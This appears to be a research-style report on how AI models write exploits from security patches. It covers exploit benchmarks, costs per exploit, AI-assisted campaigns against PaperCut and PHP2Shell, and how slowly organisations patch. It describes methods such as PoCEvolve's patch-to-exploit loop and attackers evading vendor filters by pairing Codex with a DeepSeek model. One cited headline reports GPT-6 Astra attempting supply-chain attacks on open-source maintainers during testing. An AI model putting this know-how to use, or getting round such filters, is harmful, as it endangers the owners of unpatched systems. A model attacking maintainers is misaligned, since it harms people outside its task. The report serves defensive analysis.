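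Wijayadi and colleagues also measured how much the patch helped. On 20 tasks, GPT-5.6 triggered 18 flaws with the fixed version and 11 without it. It produced five exploits with the fixed version and two without it, but this is weaker evidence because results vary so much between runs. In a separate experiment with three attempts at each of 20 tasks, 11.7 percent of attempts succeeded, and 25 percent of tasks were exploited at least once. Repeating a run can therefore increase the number of tasks exploited about as much as supplying the patch did.

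The exploits did not always use the flaw that the patch fixed. In 17 of 26 successful runs across the three agents, the patch pointed directly to the exploited flaw. In four others, the agent decided that the patched flaw was too weak and searched the old version for a better one. GPT-5.6 therefore turned a patch into an exploit for the same flaw somewhat less often than the 20 percent figure suggests.

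A written description of the flaw did not help GPT-5.6. On 50 tasks, it triggered 45 flaws and completed 12 exploits without a description, compared with 43 flaws and 10 exploits with one. If this holds more widely, vendors gain little by keeping their advisories vague once the fix is public.

For open-source software, a fix is often public before any advisory. *PoCEvolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,803 CVEs with fixes retrievable from GitHub. Developers had published the fix before the CVE in 97.1 percent of cases, by a median of 18 days and a mean of 147.

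PoCEvolve is a program that writes exploits from such a fix alone. It prompts a language model to infer the type of flaw and the affected function, then generates candidate exploits and runs them. After repeated failures, it identifies the useful parts of each attempt and rewrites its instructions to the model. In one of the paper's examples, one failed attempt had the wrong pattern of characters, another left out a required argument and a third was too short. The successful exploit combined the correct parts of all three.

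Tran and colleagues tested the program on known flaws in JavaScript packages. It succeeded on 58.4 percent with GPT-4o-mini, an older, small model, and on 85.3 percent with the newer Qwen3.7-Plus. The choice of model affected the success rate more than the rewriting of instructions did. A simpler version of the program without that rewriting succeeded on 19.5 percent with GPT-4o-mini and 77.9 percent with Qwen3.7-Plus. The average cost was at most 25 cents per flaw.

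These flaws are much easier to exploit than those in Firefox or Windows. Some let an attacker run commands or read files without arranging the program's memory, and one type only makes a program hang. The exploits can also call the vulnerable package directly, whereas a real attacker has to find an application that passes outside input to it. The result still matters because much web software depends on such packages, and at 25 cents, an attacker could try to turn every new fix into an exploit.

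### ExploitBench and ExploitGym

Anthropic and OpenAI both report scores on two benchmarks published in May 2026. One is *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which David Brumley, the 2008 paper's first author, helped to create. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser, with its normal defences on. The agent receives the patch and a short description but no proof of concept, and has 300 rounds.

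ExploitBench measures how far the agent gets, using 16 capabilities. The lowest is reaching the patched code, and the highest is running any code the attacker chooses. The ones in between include triggering the flaw and reading and writing memory, first inside V8's sandbox (a barrier meant to contain such flaws) and then outside it. Automatic checks use random values that the agent cannot know in advance, so it has to demonstrate each capability.

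The eight public models that Lee and Brumley tested could usually reach the flaw and often trigger a crash, but only GPT-5.5 ran its own code, and it did so on just one flaw. Mythos Preview did so on 18 of the 41 flaws. Cheng and colleagues report that this total rose to 21 after they added runs in which the harness prompted the model to continue if it stopped early. Google offers $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for any of these flaws, which gives some idea of how hard they are for human experts to exploit.

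*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests a later part of the process on a much larger set of 898 flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent starts with a proof of concept and a description but by default does not see the patch, so the test measures how well it turns a crash into control of the target rather than how well it reads patches. In the main test, agents had two hours per flaw, and the researchers switched off several standard defences. Mythos Preview exploited 157 flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 and GPT-5.4 exploited 54. No other model exploited more than 15.

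Scores have risen quickly since then. The table combines the May results with those in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model. The last column shows results from a newer OpenAI test with 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | New V8 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34% | 13.4% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 62% | 17.5% | – |
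| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (with fewer safeguards) | – | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% | 5.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% | 39.0% |

AppSec Adventures' *ExploitBench* (2026) reported the first two ExploitBench figures from the May leaderboard, and each is an average share of the 16 capabilities. Test conditions differ between rows and can change a score substantially. Wang and colleagues measured 13.4 percent for GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, but OpenAI reported 25.95 percent in June, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI launches new security tools and updates GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026). OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol without ExploitGym's time limit, but found that this made little difference.

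Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that GPT-6 Astra's perfect score combines five attempts per flaw. The model may also have seen information about these older flaws during training. In one task it failed on the assigned flaw and recalled a different, already known one. OpenAI built the test with newer flaws because of this concern, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The perfect score therefore does not mean that the model can break into any browser.

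The drop from 100 to 39 percent doesn't measure memorisation alone, because the new test counts only full code execution, which may be impossible for some of its flaws, and includes official Chrome releases as well as V8. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on the new test was partly due to the limit on rounds, and it reached 11.5 percent when it hit fewer limits. The 39 percent is more useful for forecasting, because attackers who exploit N-days also work on flaws too recent for the model to have studied.

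### How far ahead of trend Mythos Preview was

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines about fifteen security benchmarks into a single index. The index makes it possible to compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the scores of leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to its partners in April 2026, had a score that the line would have reached about seven months later (90 percent interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the line (interval 1 to 5 months).

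The index is good evidence of a jump, since even the low end of Mythos Preview's interval is three months. It is weaker evidence of the size of the lead over GPT-5.5, because the two models' intervals overlap. Much of the jump comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, a British government test on simulated networks and an Anthropic test on programs that hold cryptocurrency. Several older benchmarks had become too easy to distinguish between the best models.

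The ExploitGym team told Epoch AI that only 60 to 70 percent of the software flaws in its tasks could be exploited even with defences off, so Epoch AI treated 65 percent as the maximum score. This raised Mythos Preview's score from 17.5 percent of all tasks to 27 percent of those assumed to be exploitable. The result did not depend much on the exact maximum chosen.

The index mostly measures exploit writing. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at discovering flaws, because companies had also begun spending far more on looking for them. This uncertainty matters less for N-days, because the patch shows the attacker where to look.

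### What an exploit costs

An exploit costs more than the successful run that produced it, because the attacker also pays for failed runs. GPT-5.5's successful runs on ExploitGym cost $23 on average. Spending across all 898 flaws averaged about $35 per flaw, or roughly $260 for each of the 120 exploits. The table gives total spending divided by the number of exploits. The totals are calculated from each study's averages, except for Windows, where Xiao and colleagues report the total.

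| Test | Model | Share exploited | Cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows kernel patches | Mythos Preview | 8 of 21 | $2,000 |
| ExploitGym, defences off | GPT-5.4 | 54 of 898 | $420 |
| ExploitGym, defences off | GPT-5.5 | 120 of 898 | $260 |
| CyberBinGym | Claude Opus 5 | 6 of 100 | $250 |
| CyberBinGym | GPT-5.6 | 20 of 100 | $140 |
| PoCEvolve, JavaScript packages | Qwen3.7-Plus | 79.5% | $0.31 |

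According to AppSec Adventures, Mythos Preview runs that achieved full code execution on ExploitBench typically cost about $220 each. That figure excludes the cost of unsuccessful runs.

These figures cover only the fees for using the models, not the work of the people who build the harness, choose the flaws and carry out the attack. Still, even $2,000 is small next to what a ransomware group might earn from one victim, so the cost of developing an exploit now protects software with few users much less than it used to.

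### What carries over to real attacks

Many of the headline results count a flaw as solved if any one of several attempts worked. This suits exploit writing, since an attacker can fail any number of times on their own computer without anyone noticing, but it overstates reliability. When Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 50 attempts at each of 18 Firefox flaws, it produced a proof of concept on every attempt for only seven of them. Defenders should assume that a persistent attacker will get the best result of many runs, though an attacker who needs an exploit for a particular flaw by tomorrow may not get one.

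A finished exploit may also have only one chance to work against a real target. Cheng and colleagues describe one V8 flaw for which the public exploits worked only some of the time, while Mythos Preview's worked almost every time. That reliability would help attackers, but this is a single case.

Some tests cover only part of an attack. The Firefox exploits ran against SpiderMonkey on its own. In the full browser, an attacker would usually need another exploit to escape the process that displays the web page. The Windows exploits assume the attacker can already run programs on the machine as an ordinary user. Both kinds of exploit could be valuable in a break-in, but neither would be enough by itself to take over an office computer from the internet.

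Defences greatly reduce the number of successful exploits. When Wang and colleagues reran the successful ExploitGym tasks with the standard defences on, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. In CyberBinGym, GPT-5.6 repeated only two of its 20 exploits after the researchers rebuilt the programs with common protections. Some of those failures would have happened without the defences, because an agent often fails on a second attempt at a task it has already solved, but this probably doesn't explain most of the fall.

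Later models are better at getting past defences. OpenAI's experts found that GPT-6 Astra could build a complete attack on a hardened browser. The attack ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. However, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security firm Irregular, concludes that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws across a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two evaluations used different targets, so both findings may be correct. Together they suggest that strong defences still stop many attacks but no longer all of them.

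None of the exploit benchmarks includes a security team that might notice the attack. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute reports testing Mythos Preview on a simulated company network, where the full attack has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms did not count against the model.

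Access to the models is another obstacle. Researchers ran the main tests with safeguards off, which most attackers cannot do with a commercial model. When Wang and colleagues restored OpenAI's normal filters, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards any exploit, and in 88 percent of cases the filters stopped it before it took any action. The researchers did not try to disguise their requests, so this shows only that the filters handle plain ones. The filters also do not protect against a capable model that attackers can run on their own machines.

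The experiments may understate the danger in one respect. All except PoCEvolve concentrate on memory flaws, many of them in browsers and operating-system kernels, which are among the best-defended software. Attackers often choose easier targets, such as the website plugins that account for many of VulnCheck's recent entries. Exploiting a plugin rarely involves the memory manipulation that stopped most of the failed attempts in these tests, so PoCEvolve's 85 percent may be a better guide to such software than CyberBinGym's 20 percent.

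## Attacks in which AI wrote the exploits

The best-documented attack with an AI-written exploit began on 31 August 2026. An attacker used AI agents to turn a patch for PaperCut, a program that manages office printing, into a working exploit. The attacker first broke in within four hours, and two days later had broken into at least 440 servers. Few other cases are as clear, because some attackers have used AI mainly to run exploits that other people had published, and often only the attacker knows who or what wrote the code.

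### The PaperCut campaign

Organisations use PaperCut to track and charge for printing. Many run it on their own Windows servers, where it has full control of the machine by default and usually connects to the system that manages the organisation's user accounts. One of the two flaws let an outsider change PaperCut's settings without logging in, and the other let them use those settings to run code. Exploiting them did not require the memory manipulation that most agents failed at in the benchmark tests.

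The timeline comes from GreyNoise, a security company that studies attackers through a worldwide network of decoy systems.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes its advisory |
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker creates an empty workspace and downloads the advisory and the software from before and after the patch |
| 15:54 | The agents compare the two versions and develop exploits |
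| 16:09 | A new scanning tool finds 462 servers that may be vulnerable |
| 16:35 | The attacker builds a practice network with a vulnerable PaperCut server |
| 18:39 | First break-in, at an organisation in Australia |
| 21:00 | The attacker has full control of that organisation's Windows network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The mass campaign starts, entering 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
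| 17:01 | A web application firewall stops an attack |
| 23:12 | Last break-in of the day, with more than 223 servers entered |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last break-in that GreyNoise saw, for a total of at least 440 servers |

GreyNoise linked the 440 servers to 395 named organisations in 48 countries. Education accounted for 204 of the victims, probably because so many schools and universities use PaperCut. The attacker, who probably speaks Russian, had told the agents to avoid 28 countries, including Russia and China. The agents still broke into 20 servers in those countries.

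The agents ran in OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, but used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so the filters on OpenAI's own models did not apply.

The four hours is more impressive than the 26 seconds, because the attacker already had a working exploit and a list of targets when the mass campaign started, and an ordinary program can attack many servers at once. *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes the attacker's files, which the security company Blackpoint found in an open web directory after stopping one of the break-ins. The program that ran the attacks could handle 200 targets at a time, and Blackpoint classes it as conventional automation. AI helped mostly with the work a programmer would otherwise have done between runs, such as comparing versions, writing the exploit, finding out why attacks had failed and changing the code.

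One file from 1 September listed 291 failed targets by cause. On 161, the exploit reached its last step but the expected output never appeared. Another 56 rejected the change of settings. On 60, the attacker's code ran but could not create an administrator account, so some servers counted as failures had in fact been broken into. The project then made separate retry lists for particular kinds of failure. It also fixed its own mistakes, including a check that reported success before any connection had opened.

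When the attacker's own exploit didn't work reliably on some servers, the project added one from Metasploit, a public collection of attack tools. So AI wrote the campaign's first exploit, but not all of them.

GreyNoise and Blackpoint differ on how independently the agents acted. GreyNoise told SC Media (*PaperCut MF/NG flaws attacked with hundreds of AI agents*) that the "overwhelming majority of the tasks were autonomous", with a handful of human interruptions. Blackpoint writes that the campaign "is not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation". Both can be right, because a person can direct a campaign in which agents carry out nearly every task. The person directing this one was not a beginner, since attacks on other companies' products had been coming from the same internet address since early July.

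It is hard to know how much time AI saved. The PaperCut flaws were probably easier to exploit than most of the flaws in RAND's study, where the median time to develop an exploit was 22 days, and a skilled person might have written this exploit in a few days.

Taking over a victim's whole network was much harder than breaking into its PaperCut server. The attacker stole credentials from 280 of the 440 servers but became a domain administrator, with control over a whole Windows network, at only 12 organisations. Each takeover took between 5 and 144 minutes. Some of these victims had not patched flaws from 2021, and others had given PaperCut domain administrator rights.

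GreyNoise notes that the attacker did not follow up every break-in straight away, so the total of 12 partly reflects a lack of effort. Blackpoint's evidence suggests that obstacles mattered too. On 3 September the attacker was still working on 398 systems and had marked 367 of them as failed or incomplete. Security software had also blocked some of the attacker's tools. A web application firewall from Cloudflare, which filters requests before they reach a server, protected at least one target, but that is too few cases to estimate how often such firewalls would work.

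### What time-to-exploit leaves out

Attackers were already exploiting both flaws when PaperCut released its emergency patches on 27 August, as SC Media notes. By the usual definitions, time-to-exploit was therefore zero or negative before this attacker opened a workspace, and the campaign of 31 August did not affect the figure.

AI changed who attacked next and how many organisations they reached. An organisation that patched within three days would have escaped this campaign, though perhaps not the earlier attackers. The office in the earlier example, which patches on day 10, would have been open to attack throughout the campaign.

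Attackers might have broken into some of the victims' servers anyway. The Metasploit version was public by 9 September at the latest, when Blackpoint published its findings, and other attackers could have used it on any server that was still unpatched. AI may therefore have brought mass exploitation forward by days rather than months. The exploitation catalogues do not record when each group of attackers first used a flaw or how many systems it entered, so researchers cannot measure that effect from them.

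### PHP2Shell

PHP2Shell is a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites. Together they let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug* reports that researchers used AI to uncover the weakness, and *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that frontier AI found it before attackers did. Researchers at the security company Wiz, who helped disclose the flaws, said the best AI models had made it much easier to build a working exploit (Cross, 2026, *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities*). These statements describe researchers' use of AI, not attackers'.

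The evidence about attackers comes mainly from decoys. Moses, writing on Amazon's security blog, reports an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October 2026, four days before they became public. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes the first 48 hours of attacks on another company's decoys, and GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) covers events up to 28 October.

| Event | Date | Days from patch |
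|---|---|---|
| First known attempt on Amazon's decoys | 17 October | −4 |
| First request resembling the exploit on OffSeq's decoys | 20 October | −1 (about 16 hours before) |
| PHP's developers release the patch | 21 October | 0 |
| CISA lists both flaws as exploited | 26 October | 5 |
| First successful attack on a GreyNoise decoy | 28 October | 7 |

Depending on which event stops the clock, time-to-exploit for the same flaws is anywhere from minus four days to seven.

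The attempt Amazon recorded came from an address on a commercial anonymisation network, while the people preparing the fix were still keeping the flaws secret. The sender was probably hostile, because an authorised tester would have had little reason to attack somebody else's decoy this way. But neither the request nor its address shows whether AI wrote the exploit. The sender could have found the flaws independently, with or without AI, or learned of them from someone else. OffSeq reports that details leaked before the patch.

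After the patch, GreyNoise counted 209,276 exploitation attempts through 28 October but confirmed only two successes, both from one address. Only decoys with vulnerable software could record a success, so these numbers do not give a success rate for real websites. They do suggest that many people had exploit code that did not work reliably.

This helps to reconcile two reports that appear to conflict. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) says that mass activity began shortly after the patch, whereas the headline of SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* suggests the opposite. Attempts were widespread, but successful break-ins were much harder to find. However, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that attackers with links to China compromised 24 firewalls.

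PHP2Shell is good evidence that AI can find serious flaws in old, widely used software, but weak evidence that attackers used AI to write exploits.

### Agents that use other people's exploits

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attacker whose agent mostly downloaded exploits. The attacker, a Chinese speaker based in Zhuhai, used Telegram to instruct the agent, which also ran on a DeepSeek model. On 7 May 2026 the agent downloaded a public exploit for Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 Langflow servers on the internet and one vulnerable target. The attack failed because that server lacked the settings the exploit needed.

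The agent then compared ten product families in search of a better opportunity. It chose n8n, a program for automating office tasks, partly because the public exploit was popular on the code-sharing site GitHub. A search found 25,209 n8n servers in China, and the agent probed about 40 of them. Three ran vulnerable versions, but the exploit also needed a web form that anyone could use without logging in, and the agent found none before the recovered session ended.

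The attacker had more success with manual attacks, stealing data from three organisations through a flaw in a Citrix network product and running commands on 11 servers that had Marimo, a data-analysis program, installed. Unit 42 concludes that the agent failed only narrowly and would have succeeded against servers with weaker settings. That is plausible, but the agent never had to write an exploit. It mostly saved the attacker time in choosing targets, and Unit 42 estimates that it did hundreds of hours of this work in minutes.

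This contrast between failed AI attacks and successful manual ones is uncertain, because AI may have helped with the successful attacks too. The folders where the attacker developed exploits contained signs of Codex use, but Unit 42 recovered no Codex conversations, and the attacker's settings limited what Codex stored.

Other tools could make such attacks easier to repeat. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Google uncovered an AI framework designed to analyse security patches and generate exploits from them. The discovery is direct evidence that someone has tried to turn the first stage of the PaperCut campaign into a reusable process. However, the framework's purpose doesn't show how well it works or how many systems anyone has broken into with it.

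Another framework, ARTEX, takes instructions in plain language and has AI agents carry them out. The FBI issued an alert about it on 13 November. Arete's *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices* reports that criminals and state-backed groups use ARTEX, and that about 4,100 internet addresses may host it. Some of those addresses may not be used in attacks, so the figure measures the tool's availability better than its use. The developer has removed the original code, but copies remain available.

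### How investigators recognise AI

An exploit that arrives over a network usually carries little trace of its author, so the best evidence comes from the attacker's own computers. In the PaperCut case, Blackpoint found progress notes written as if by an assistant working for a user, including a note that a long scan had been "interrupted by user". Coding tools such as Codex and Claude Code also leave logs of the attacker's prompts, and Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on a large collection of these logs. Agents sometimes leak evidence over the network too. Moses reports that, between 3 October and 5 November 2026, Amazon's decoys received requests from ARTEX agents that contained the agents' working memory from real campaigns.

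AI companies have records too. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused some of the requests and that it had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the attacker. But a company can do this only when the attacker uses its models.

Without such records, investigators have to infer AI use from behaviour. Antipov (2026), in *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации*, describes an intruder that performed 94 operations on an Amazon decoy in under 13 minutes without a syntax error. The decoy offered tools that the intruder could not have seen before. The intruder chose one 348 milliseconds after reading their descriptions and used it correctly. An ordinary script could work as fast but could not use unfamiliar tools. The longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the intruder changed tactics. Amazon concluded with moderate confidence that the intruder was an autonomous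 AI agent. This is fairly good evidence that an agent chose its own actions, but it doesn't show who writes exploits, because the intruder used tools that the decoy supplied.

The style of the code is weaker evidence that AI wrote it. Amazon also investigated an attacker who used AI to break into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Amazon considered the attacker's code typical of unrefined AI output because it failed in unusual situations, but inexperienced programmers write code like that too. According to CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says*, Amazon saw no exploitation of FortiGate flaws, so the campaign provides no example of an AI-written exploit.

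Because the best evidence comes from attackers' mistakes, the known cases over-represent careless attackers. The PaperCut attacker left a directory open to the internet. In Unit 42's case, the agent started a file server in the attacker's home folder, exposing passwords for online services, target lists and its own logs. An attacker who runs a model privately, protects the files and deletes the logs may leave investigators nothing but the exploit. Well-resourced groups are the most likely to take these precautions, so they are probably missing from the public record more often than opportunists.

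There is also a bias toward overcounting, because many of the companies that report these cases sell protection against AI-assisted attacks. Unit 42's report advertises such a service. The bias matters little when investigators have the attacker's logs, but more when they can judge only from the speed of an attack or the style of its code. The number of published cases is therefore a poor guide to how often attackers use AI to write exploits.

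## How fast patches are installed, and what could speed them up

Organisations needed to patch within three days to escape the PaperCut campaign, and few patch that quickly. One large study from 2026 found that the median time to fix a flaw that attackers already use was about six weeks, and another found it was about three months. Some systems never get the patch.

Systems can stay exposed for three reasons after developers write a fix. The developers may take weeks or months to release an update that contains it. Administrators may then wait to install the update. Some systems never receive it because the manufacturer has stopped supporting them or because nobody remembers they exist. Each problem needs its own remedy, since releasing updates faster doesn't protect a router whose maker has gone out of business.

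### Estimating an uptake curve

A patch uptake curve shows S(t), the share of affected systems still unpatched t days after the fix came out. Analysts can't calculate this share just by counting, because companies retire computers or stop scanning them, and studies end while many systems are still unpatched. They instead estimate it with survival analysis, the statistical methods medical researchers use in studies that follow patients.

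The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, divides time into intervals. For each one, it takes the systems still under observation and works out what share of them stayed unpatched, then multiplies these shares together. Suppose a scanner finds 100 vulnerable servers and administrators patch 40 in the first week, leaving 60 percent. Ten of the remaining 60 then vanish from the scans. Administrators patch 25 of the other 50 by day 30, so

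S(30) = 60/100 × 25/50 = 0.30.

Counting the ten missing servers as unpatched would put the unpatched share at 35 percent, and leaving them out from the start would put it at 28 percent. The method assumes that administrators patched the missing servers as quickly as the rest, which is doubtful if the servers disappeared because nobody was maintaining them.

A worse mistake is to average installation times only for systems that have received the patch, because this leaves out the slowest ones. The error resembles right truncation in the exploitation data, but it is easier to avoid because scanners can detect unpatched servers.

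The choice between median and mean also matters. Suppose that out of 100 computers, 55 get a patch on day 5, 36 on day 30 and nine not at all that year. The median is 5 days, but the computers spend an average of 46 days of the year unpatched, and the nine that never get the patch account for 71 percent of that time. Patching the fastest 55 on day 1 instead would cut the total by only 5 percent, while patching the nine on day 30 would cut it by 65 percent. An attacker who can use any unpatched machine benefits mostly from the slowest computers, which the median does not reflect.

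### Six weeks or three months

The 2026 edition of Verizon's annual review of data breaches covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31 percent of the breaches, and this was the most common way in for the first time in the review's 19-year history.

Verizon's patching data covers more than 13,000 organisations, according to Simulint's *Vulnerability Exploitation Is Now the #1 Way Attackers Get In*. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that their median time to fully fix flaws in CISA's catalogue rose from 32 days to 43, and that they fully fixed only 26 percent of them. A year earlier they had fixed 38 percent. The typical organisation had 16 listed flaws to patch, up from 11, according to CISO Platform.

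The 43-day median presumably covers only the flaws that organisations finished fixing, which were just over a quarter of the total. "Fully fixed" is also a strict test, because a company that has patched a thousand laptops but missed one doesn't meet it.

The security company Qualys, which supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records, counts each flaw on each system as a separate case. Organisations look much faster by this measure. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that 35 percent of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw. The median time from detecting a case to closing it was nine days, the same as before.

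Organisations patched more slowly in 2025 than in 2024 but still faster than three years earlier, measured by the share of cases still open at 28 days. That share was 27 percent in 2024, the best year on record. Abbasi's totals for the start of the four-year series, 31 million open cases out of 68.7 million, imply a share of about 45 percent. Abbasi describes 2025 as the year in which defenders fell behind, based on the comparison with 2024.

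The number of cases grew by 78 percent in a year, to 527 million. Organisations patched 64 million of them before CISA listed the flaw, 30 percent more than the year before, but a smaller share of the total. Abbasi concludes that defenders maintained their pace while the workload grew. That is plausible, although the number of cases also rises when Qualys scans more computers. The number of flaws per organisation, which rose about 45 percent, from 11 to 16, is a better measure of the extra work.

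The tail in this data is too thick for a simple model. If administrators patched a constant fraction of the remaining systems each day, a curve that stood at 35 percent on day 28 would have a half-life of 18.5 days, and only about 0.1 percent of cases would be open after six months. Abbasi instead reports a tail of 9 percent, or about 47 million cases, with no prospect of closure soon. A better model treats these systems as a separate group:

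S(t) = 0.09 + 0.91 × 2^(−t/15.5).

In this formula, 9 percent of systems stay unpatched indefinitely. Among the rest, the number still unpatched halves every 15.5 days. Two data points are not enough to test the formula, but a forecast without the constant 9 percent would predict far too few old, unpatched systems.

*Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the credit-rating agency found a median patching time of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to have used and 107 days for the rest. The data, from February 2026, covers flaws disclosed in the previous two years. It came from Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security largely by observing their systems from the internet.

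| Study | What it times | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Complete fix of a CISA-listed flaw across an organisation | More than 13,000 organisations | Median 43 days; 26% of flaws fully fixed |
| Abbasi | One flaw on one system, from CISA's listing | 527 million cases from Qualys | 35% open at 28 days; about 9% in the long tail |
| Moody's | Disclosure to patch, exploited flaws | Organisations that Bitsight observes | Median 87 days |
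| Moody's | Disclosure to patch, other flaws | Organisations that Bitsight observes | Median 107 days |

Several differences raise Moody's figure. It is measured from disclosure, which can come long before a company's scanner detects the flaw or CISA lists it. Its median also seems to include flaws that organisations never fixed, since Poireault describes half of them as still open after three months. Qualys and Tenable, which both contributed to Verizon's report, sell tools for finding unpatched systems, so their customers have already decided to spend money on the problem, while Bitsight can observe companies that have not.

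Moody's 87 days is a better starting point than Verizon's 43 for estimating how long an ordinary company stays open to attack after a disclosure. Verizon's figure better reflects how long a well-equipped organisation takes to finish patching once it has started. Based on Moody's other comparison, news of attacks appears to speed up patching only modestly, by 20 days out of 107, though exploited flaws may also be in products that are harder to patch.

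### Computers that update themselves and equipment that cannot

Some systems are patched much faster than any of these medians. Centrally managed Windows updates can reach about 90 percent of devices in roughly a week. In 2011, most Firefox users in Barth and colleagues' study also updated within days. In both cases the software fetches the update itself, and people need to act only if they want to delay it.

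Verizon is more pessimistic about how fast patching can get. Quoted in runZero's *Beyond bugs*, it suggests that patching may have a "speed of light", because even the best organisations fix only 30 to 40 percent of cases in the first week after detection. This is better understood as a limit on patching that waits for people to assess, test and approve each change, since automatic updates are already faster.

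Home routers, security cameras, factory controllers and hospital scanners are among the slowest devices to be patched. Many have no automatic updates, and some get no updates at all because the manufacturer has ended support. Others are hard to patch because they run continuously or because the owner would have to pay a technician to visit. VulnCheck's data show that attackers still exploit flaws that have been public for years. For a hospital that owns both laptops and scanners, a single median patch time would be a poor estimate for either.

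### Android phones and the wait for a release

Even an Android phone that installs every update on the day it arrives can be months behind on security fixes. Android uses a version of the Linux kernel. A kernel fix first appears in the main Linux code, where anyone can read it. It then passes to Linux's long-term versions, to Google's Android version and finally to the phone maker's software.

*Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) tested whether AI could write exploits during that wait. The study started with 152 publicly catalogued Linux flaws from a 33-month period. For each flaw, a language model picked an Android version from the year before the fix and checked that it contained the flaw. An AI agent then wrote an ordinary app that triggered the flaw on a virtual phone, and the researchers told the agent to turn the app into an exploit. The agent could install development tools but could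 not search the web for existing exploits.

The app passed only if it took full control of a freshly started virtual phone, switched off Android's main access restrictions and read a secret file. The phone's normal defences were on, unlike in the main ExploitGym test. The agents triggered 38 of the 152 flaws and produced working exploits for 17. A successful exploit took a median of 14.3 hours of agent time and $321 in model fees, and the typical exploit worked nine times out of ten. Adapted versions succeeded in 12 of 14 trials on real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones. All the models were publicly available.

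The fixes for these flaws took a median of 181 days to get from Linux to the Pixel phones. That number comes from only eight combinations of flaw and phone, and it leaves out combinations that had no fix by the end of the study, so the true delay is probably longer. Leaving out missing fixes can lower the median a lot. In an earlier stage of the process, fixes took a median of 21.5 days to reach Google's Android kernel branches when Shehada and Qian counted only the branches that had received them, but at least 71.4 days when they included the rest.

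On the day of their release, 64 percent of the Pixel software versions in the study contained at least one of the 17 flaws whose CVE was already public. Users could do nothing about this, because no newer software was available. The wait is also much longer than Firefox's typical 19 days.

Part of the cause may be that nobody had recognised the danger. Only three of the 17 flaws appeared in Android's security bulletins during the study, which suggests that the other fixes were delivered with routine changes. Google could run the same kind of system to identify which Linux fixes to speed up. The 17 exploits could not take over a phone remotely by themselves, because an attacker would have to get a malicious app onto the phone or combine the exploit with another one.

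### Why administrators wait

Patches sometimes break things. In July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. The update contained new rules for detecting attacks rather than a fix for a flaw, but a faulty patch sent to millions of computers at once could do similar damage. Administrators have a reason to wait, because an untested patch may cause a failure that everyone notices and a two-week delay usually causes no harm.

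Careful organisations try each patch on a few computers before installing it widely. Many patches also need a restart, which the owner of a payment system or a production line may allow only on certain nights. If the patched program runs on several servers that depend on one another, administrators have to restart them in the right order and have a plan for undoing the change. These steps don't get faster when an attacker already has a working exploit.

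The number of patches has also grown sharply. Microsoft released a record 622 fixes in July, then more than 1,400 in October (Muncaster, 2026, *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs*) and another 1,093 in November (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). A year earlier, the average was around 100 a month. Microsoft credits AI with helping to find and fix so many flaws.

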